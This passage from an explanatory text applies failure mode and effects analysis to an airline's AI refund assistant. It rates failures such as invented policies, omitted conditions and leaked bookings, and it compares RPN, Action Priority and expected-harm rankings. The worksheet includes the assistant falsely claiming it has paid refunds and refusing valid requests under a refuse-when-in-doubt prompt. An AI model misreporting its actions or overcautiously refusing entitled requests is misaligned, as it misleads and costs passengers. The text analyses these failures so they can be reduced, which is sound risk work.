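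Each failure mode has to describe something a reviewer can observe. A first draft might include "hallucination", "outdated document" and "angry customer". An outdated document is a cause and an angry customer is an effect, so both belong in other columns. "Hallucination" is too vague for two reviewers to apply consistently, so the team replaces it with "invents a refund policy", which it defines as stating a rule that appears in none of the airline's documents, past or present.

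### Rules for overlaps, and a test

Some outputs still fit two failure modes. If the assistant invents a rule and then pays a refund under it, the team counts only the payment as a failure and records the invented rule as the cause. If the assistant refuses a valid request because of an invented rule, the team counts the failure as an invented policy, because a passenger who believes the rule has no reason to contact staff. "Refuses a valid request" therefore covers only refusals that don't cite an invented rule.

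Reviewers need archived policies as well as current ones to tell an invented policy from a real one that does not apply. In Moffatt's case, the decision does not establish whether Air Canada had ever accepted applications after travel, so the chatbot's rule could have been either outdated or invented.

Two reviewers then label 400 conversations separately, with an "other" category for failures that fit no mode. Where they disagree, the team rewrites the definition or adds a rule. They find 58 failures and put nine of them in "other". In four of the nine, the assistant said it had paid a refund when it had not, and the team makes this the eighth mode. The six questions should have revealed it earlier, but the team had looked for contradictions only within the answers and within the payments, not between the two. The remaining five failures have nothing in common (one was an answer in the wrong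 language), so they stay in "other". The team keeps the category after the test because a sudden increase in "other" failures would suggest that a new failure mode has appeared.

| Failure mode | Example of a cause | Worst credible effect | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a refund policy | No document covers the question | Passenger buys an expensive ticket and cannot get the promised refund | 7 |
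| Leaves out a condition | The condition is in a separate document | Passenger misses a deadline and loses several hundred dollars | 7 |
| Quotes a rule that does not apply | Last year's policy is still in the document store | Same as for an invented policy | 7 |
| Says it has paid a refund when it has not | The payment system times out | Passenger waits weeks for the money | 5 |
| Pays a refund that the policy does not allow | A fraudster makes up a story | Airline repeatedly loses up to $200 | 6 |
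| Refuses a valid request | The prompt tells the assistant to refuse when in doubt | Passenger has to contact staff | 3 |
| Reveals another passenger's booking | Two passengers have the same surname | A stalker learns when and where someone will land | 9 |
| Pays the wrong amount | The assistant misreads the fare type | Passenger gets up to $200 too little | 5 |

### Rating severity and occurrence

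The severity rating is based on the worst credible effect, as in the section on medication reviews. A 9 or 10 means serious, irreversible harm, 7 or 8 the loss of a trip or several hundred dollars, 4 to 6 smaller losses and long delays, 2 or 3 inconvenience, and 1 no noticeable effect.

The severity rating (S) of 3 for wrongful refusals assumes that passengers follow the refusal's instructions for reaching staff, who then grant the request. If many passengers give up instead, they lose money they were entitled to, and S should be 7. The team can check this by counting how many wrongly refused passengers went on to contact staff.

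The team rates occurrence on the scale in Reliamag's *How to Perform FMEA*, where one failure in 8 rates an 8, one in 20 a 7, one in 80 a 6, one in 400 a 5, one in 2,000 a 4, one in 15,000 a 3 and one in 150,000 a 2. iGrafx's *FMEA Risk Priority Ranking Reference* gives the same values for the upper ratings and credits them to AIAG. A rate between two values gets the higher rating. The team estimates the rates per conversation, allowing for chance and for errors in judging, as the previous section explains.

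An occurrence rating of 2 would be hard to justify for most language model failures, but disclosure can be checked in every conversation. The logs record who passed the identity check and whose booking appeared in the answer, and ordinary software compares the two. It has found no disclosure in 450,000 conversations, which supports a rate below 1 in 150,000.

For fraud, the team bases O on the success rate of simulated attacks, as suggested in the previous section. Testers succeed in up to one in 20 attacks within the five attempts the software allows.

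### Measuring detection

Many detection scales define their ratings only in words. On Reliamag's scale, an 8 means a "remote" chance of detection, a 7 "very low" and a 6 "low". Two people could easily disagree about which of these describes a link that few passengers open. The airline's team therefore bases D on the measured share of failures that get past the controls, in ten equal bands. D is 1 if no more than 10% get past and 10 if more than 90% do.

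To rate the first line, the team takes 400 conversations in which the assistant invented a policy. An automatic filter for forbidden promises stops 60 of them. The team shows the other 340 to volunteers who play the passenger, with the usual link to the policy page below each answer, and they notice the error in 40. The remaining 300, or 75% of the original 400, get past both controls, so D is 8. The 95% interval runs from 71% to 79%, which is within the band for that rating. Because the team tests the controls one after the other, it doesn't have to assume that they fail independently.

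Volunteers in a test probably read more carefully than a traveller who has just lost a relative. The tribunal also saw no reason why customers should have to double-check, so the airline could reasonably leave customers' checks out of the calculation. D would then rise to 9, because the filter alone misses 85%.

Passengers miss these errors partly because the model states a false rule, such as an invented deadline, with the same grammar and confident tone as a true one. They also ask because they do not know the answer, and they would often like the invented policy to be true. They may learn that it is false only when staff reject their claim, after they have spent the money.

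Ranjith (2026), in *Applying FMEA to AI-Augmented Medical Devices*, notes that AI failures are often silent and suggests that D will typically fall between 6 and 10. This is a practitioner's rule of thumb without published measurements, but it is a sensible starting point for text that no one checks. It is too pessimistic where software can verify the result, such as a refund amount. Teams are usually too optimistic, though. Reliamag describes a common mistake in which teams give a 2 to an inspection that catches "most" defects, when field data would support a 4 or 5.

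| Failure mode | Occurrence | Detection | S × O × D = RPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a refund policy | 6: questions often go beyond the documents | 8: few passengers open the link | 7 × 6 × 8 = 336 |
| Leaves out a condition | 5: answers are usually long and complete | 9: nothing shows that a condition is missing | 7 × 5 × 9 = 315 |
| Quotes a rule that does not apply | 5: few policies have changed recently | 8: the rule looks genuine | 7 × 5 × 8 = 280 |
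| Says it has paid a refund when it has not | 6: the payment system sometimes times out | 8: refunds normally take days to arrive | 5 × 6 × 8 = 240 |
| Pays a refund that the policy does not allow | 7: some made-up stories work | 4: staff approve refunds over $100 | 6 × 7 × 4 = 168 |
| Refuses a valid request | 8: the assistant refuses when in doubt | 6: staff reread only the refusals that passengers dispute | 3 × 8 × 6 = 144 |
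| Reveals another passenger's booking | 2: passengers must pass an identity check | 7: a filter masks names but not flights | 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 |
| Pays the wrong amount | 5: most fares are simple | 3: software recalculates standard fares | 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 |

### Why the product has no fixed meaning

Disclosure of a booking ranks seventh by RPN, below a refusal that forces someone to make a phone call. We need to know what the RPN measures before accepting or rejecting this ranking.

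S, O and D are ordinal ratings, so they put failures in order without fixing the distances between them. A severity of 9 is worse than a 3, but not necessarily three times as bad. If the team had rated the refusal's severity 2 instead of 3, all eight failure modes would still be in the same order of severity, but the refusal's RPN would fall from 144 to 96, below the 126 for disclosure. The order of these two failures by RPN therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of number.

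The occurrence scale distorts the product even more. An O of 8 is four times an O of 2, but the failure rates they represent, one in 8 and one in 150,000, differ by a factor of 18,750. Textbooks also assign different rates to the same rating. Anderson prints two textbook scales, one defining a 2 as one failure in 100,000 and the other as one in 500 million.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, makes the general argument that multiplication requires a scale with equal intervals and a true zero, such as money or weight, and that ordinal ratings have neither. Wheeler also shows that multiplying the ratings discards information, since their 1,000 possible combinations produce only 120 different RPNs. An RPN of 360 can describe either a safety hazard or a flaw in a car's finish, each affecting one vehicle in three.

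His alternative is to write the three ratings as a single code and sort by severity, then occurrence, then detection. Disclosure (927) would come first, followed by the invented policy (768) and the refusal (386). This ordering doesn't depend on the distances between ratings, but a higher severity always outranks any combination of occurrence and detection. As a reader of Wheeler's column pointed out, an 811 ranks above a 799, so a failure that hardly ever happens and never gets past the controls would rank above a slightly milder one that happens constantly and that nobody catches.

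### Looking up the Action Priority

The Action Priority table in the car industry's handbook gives the most weight to severity and the least to detection. Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software company's guide, reproduces it. These are the rows for the invented policy, the disclosure and the refusal:

| Failure mode | Row for S | Row for O | Row for D | Action Priority | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
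| Invents a refund policy | 7–8 | 6–7 | 7–10 | High | 336 |
| Reveals another passenger's booking | 9–10 | 2–3 | 7–10 | High | 126 |
| Refuses a valid request | 2–3 | 8–10 | 5–6 | Medium | 144 |

For a high priority, the team has to recommend an action or record why the existing controls are good enough. For a medium priority it should do so, and for a low priority it may. Disclosure is now a high priority, although its RPN was too low to draw attention to it. The two other errors in policy answers are also high, the false claim of payment and the unauthorised refund are medium, and the wrong amount is low.

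The two methods can disagree widely. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that a low-priority line can have an RPN of up to 210. According to Relyence's table, a high-priority line can have an RPN as low as 54 (S 9, O 6, D 1). In the simulation, 32% of the lines were high priority, while 51% had an RPN of at least 100. All ratings were equally common, which is unlikely in a real worksheet, so those percentages do not predict how much work a team would save.

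Action Priority also has limits. A severity of 9 does not guarantee a high priority, although Reliamag's summary of the table suggests that it does. Disclosure has a high priority only because 65% of the leaks the team planted got past the filter. If a better filter let through 55%, D would be 6 and the priority would be medium. At 35%, D would be 4 and the priority would be low, although the stalker could do just as much harm. The handbook also has its own criteria for D, so a team that defines D by measured shares should check that the table's groups still make sense. The table also does not rank the four high-priority lines against each other. Barsalou stresses that it sets the priority of action and does not measure the level of risk.

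### Comparing expected harm

To measure risk, a team can multiply real quantities instead of ratings:

$$\text{expected harm} = P(\text{failure}) \times E[\text{severity} \mid \text{failure}]$$

The second factor is the average severity of a failure when one occurs. Pan and colleagues recommend a formula of this kind, and *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses one for its safety score. The result has a fixed meaning only if severity is measured on a scale with a true zero, such as money. In the table below, the airline's team takes the highest rate that each O rating allows, counts only the failures that get past the controls, and estimates the combined cost of an average failure to the passenger and the airline.

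| Failure mode | Failures per 150,000 conversations | Share past the controls | Average cost | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a refund policy | 1,875 | 75% | $60 | $84,375 |
| Refuses a valid request | 18,750 | 55% | $5 | $51,563 |
| Reveals another passenger's booking | 1 | 65% | $5,000 | $3,250 |

This calculation gives the same order as the RPN, so ranking refusals above disclosure is not absurd in itself, because thousands of wasted phone calls add up. Its advantage is that the team can defend or correct each number, while RPN scores such as 144 and 126 have no meaningful unit.

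The $5,000 figure is the weak point because it covers the usual consequences of a disclosure, such as an investigation and compensation, but leaves out the stalker. Suppose the team values a death at $10 million. If one disclosure in 1,000 leads to a death, the average cost rises to $15,000 and the expected harm to $9,750, which is still the lowest of the three. If one in 50 does, the expected harm is $133,250, the highest of the three. No airline has the data to know which rate is closer to the truth, so the ranking depends on a guess.

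Pan and colleagues expect this problem to be common with agents, since most of their failures are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason: an average can hide the rare catastrophes of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. But their safety score is a poor guide to catastrophes because it weights violations at 0.25, 0.5 or 1, so the worst counts only four times as much as the mildest.

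One solution is to set a separate limit for catastrophic failures, as aviation does. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The airline could accept no more than one disclosure per million conversations, whatever the expected harm. It would need three million conversations without a disclosure to show that it meets this limit, so for now it would have to improve the controls without proof that they meet it.

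Another is to keep the details visible. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as a set of triplets, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* explains as scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence. A good worksheet line already contains all three. Multiplying the probability and consequence into one number hides the difference between thousands of phone calls and one possible death, which is what the managers need to decide about.

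### What the RPN is still good for

In *MFMEA-2* (2012), before it introduced Action Priority, AIAG advised against using the RPN as the main measure of risk. Many teams still use it, and they have some good reasons. It takes seconds to calculate, needs no table and usually separates high-priority lines from low-priority ones. In Barsalou's simulation, the average RPN was 340 for high-priority lines, 155 for medium and 52 for low. Some agreement was inevitable because the RPN and Action Priority use the same ratings, but it means that a team that starts at the top of an RPN list will seldom start with something trivial.

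The best defence of the RPN is that it prompts discussion. One reader of Wheeler's column called it an aid to engineering judgement, not a substitute for it. Another sorts failures into three severity classes and uses the RPN only within each class, which would have kept disclosure above refusals. Carnegie Mellon University's slides, *Risk Priority Number* (2014), offer a weighted sum as an alternative to the product. With equal weights, the invented policy gets 21, disclosure 18 and the refusal 17. But adding ratings also assumes equal distances between them, so the sum too is only a starting point for discussion.

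The odd ranking of disclosure gives the airline's team a good reason to look at the ratings again. Someone asks why a refusal ranks higher, and the team discovers that it gave the refusal an S of 3 by assuming that passengers would phone. With an S of 7, the refusal would have an RPN of 336, the same as the invented policy. The team could easily have missed this assumption if it hadn't compared the lines.

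The RPN is harmful when organisations use it as a pass mark. Reliamag describes a team that had three failure modes with an RPN above 200 and completed none of the actions. At the next review, the team lowered the ratings until all three fell below 100. AIAG's 2012 manual also advises against such thresholds. Even Wheeler, who considers the RPN nonsense and says he never uses FMEA, admits that an FMEA before production is better than doing nothing.

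### Adding a control and rating every line again

The team decides to address invented policies. It adds a program that checks each rule the assistant states or applies against a register of the policies in force for the passenger's ticket. If the program finds no supporting clause, it withholds the answer and passes the conversation to staff. To make the check workable, the team also changes the prompt so that the assistant states only what a single clause supports.

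It then retests all eight lines, because a change aimed at one failure can affect others, as happened when the CREOLA team had its model list facts before writing a note.

| Failure mode | S, O, D before | S, O, D after | RPN | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a refund policy | 7, 6, 8 | 7, 6, **3** | 336 → 126 | High → High |
| Leaves out a condition | 7, 5, 9 | 7, **6**, 9 | 315 → 378 | High → High |
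| Quotes a rule that does not apply | 7, 5, 8 | 7, 5, **2** | 280 → 70 | High → Medium |
| Says it has paid a refund when it has not | 5, 6, 8 | 5, 6, 8 | 240 → 240 | Medium → Medium |
| Pays a refund that the policy does not allow | 6, 7, 4 | 6, 7, **2** | 168 → 84 | Medium → Medium |
| Refuses a valid request | 3, 8, 6 | 3, **9**, 6 | 144 → 162 | Medium → Medium |
| Reveals another passenger's booking | 9, 2, 7 | 9, **3**, 7 | 126 → 189 | High → High |
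| Pays the wrong amount | 5, 5, 3 | 5, 5, 3 | 75 → 75 | Low → Low |

The check stops all but 100 of the 400 invented policies, so D falls from 8 to 3. It also catches most outdated rules and most refunds that no clause allows.

Three lines on the worksheet get worse. The check sometimes fails to find a clause that exists, and these false alarms raise the share of conversations with a wrongly refused request from 11% to 15%. Pan and colleagues count the burden of false alarms as one measure of how well monitoring works, and it has its own line on this worksheet. The assistant also omits conditions more often, because they are often in a different clause from the rule and the new prompt discourages it from combining clauses. The rate of these omissions rises from one conversation in 500 to one in 200, and this line now has the highest RPN. The check can't catch them because every sentence that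 remains has a supporting clause.

Disclosure gets a higher O, although nobody has seen one. Staff who take over a conversation now look up the booking again, sometimes by surname, and could open the wrong one. The 450,000 conversations before this change are not evidence about the new step. The airline has had 45,000 conversations since the change, none with a disclosure, which supports only a rate below 1 in 15,000, so O is 3. If the new step is safe, the rating will come down again as more conversations pass without a disclosure.

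By the dollar estimates, the expected harm from invented policies falls by about $56,000 per 150,000 conversations, while the extra refusals cost about $16,500. If omitting a condition costs as much on average as inventing a policy, and about 85% of omissions get past the controls, the extra omissions cost another $23,000. Together, these costs offset roughly 70% of the gain, not counting the benefit from fewer outdated rules or the unknown change in the risk of disclosure. The control is probably still worth having, but the fall in RPN from 336 to 126 greatly exaggerates its value.

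Action Priority errs in the other direction. Invented policies still have a high priority, although the number that reach passengers has fallen by two-thirds. With an S of 7 and an O of 6, the table gives a high priority unless D is 1. To reach medium at the present D, the team has to make the failure rarer. Moore and colleagues likewise list better detection as the last option. The assistant could, for example, show the relevant section of the policy verbatim, with its conditions, instead of paraphrasing a clause. If this cut the rate of invented policies to one in 400, O would fall to 5 and the priority to medium. The assistant would probably also omit conditions less often.

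None of the severity ratings changed, which is normal. A check makes an invented policy less likely to reach a passenger, but it doesn't reduce the harm to a passenger who relies on one. Barsalou notes that reducing severity usually takes a new concept. In one of his examples, a university planning student housing lowered the severity of high renovation costs from 7 to 3 by choosing interior rooms whose layout it could easily change. The airline could stop showing bookings in the chat and instead send the details to the email address on the booking. Someone who opened the wrong booking would then see none of its details, and its owner would receive a puzzling email. The team would have to rate all eight lines again, starting with refusals, because some passengers can no longer open the email account they booked with.
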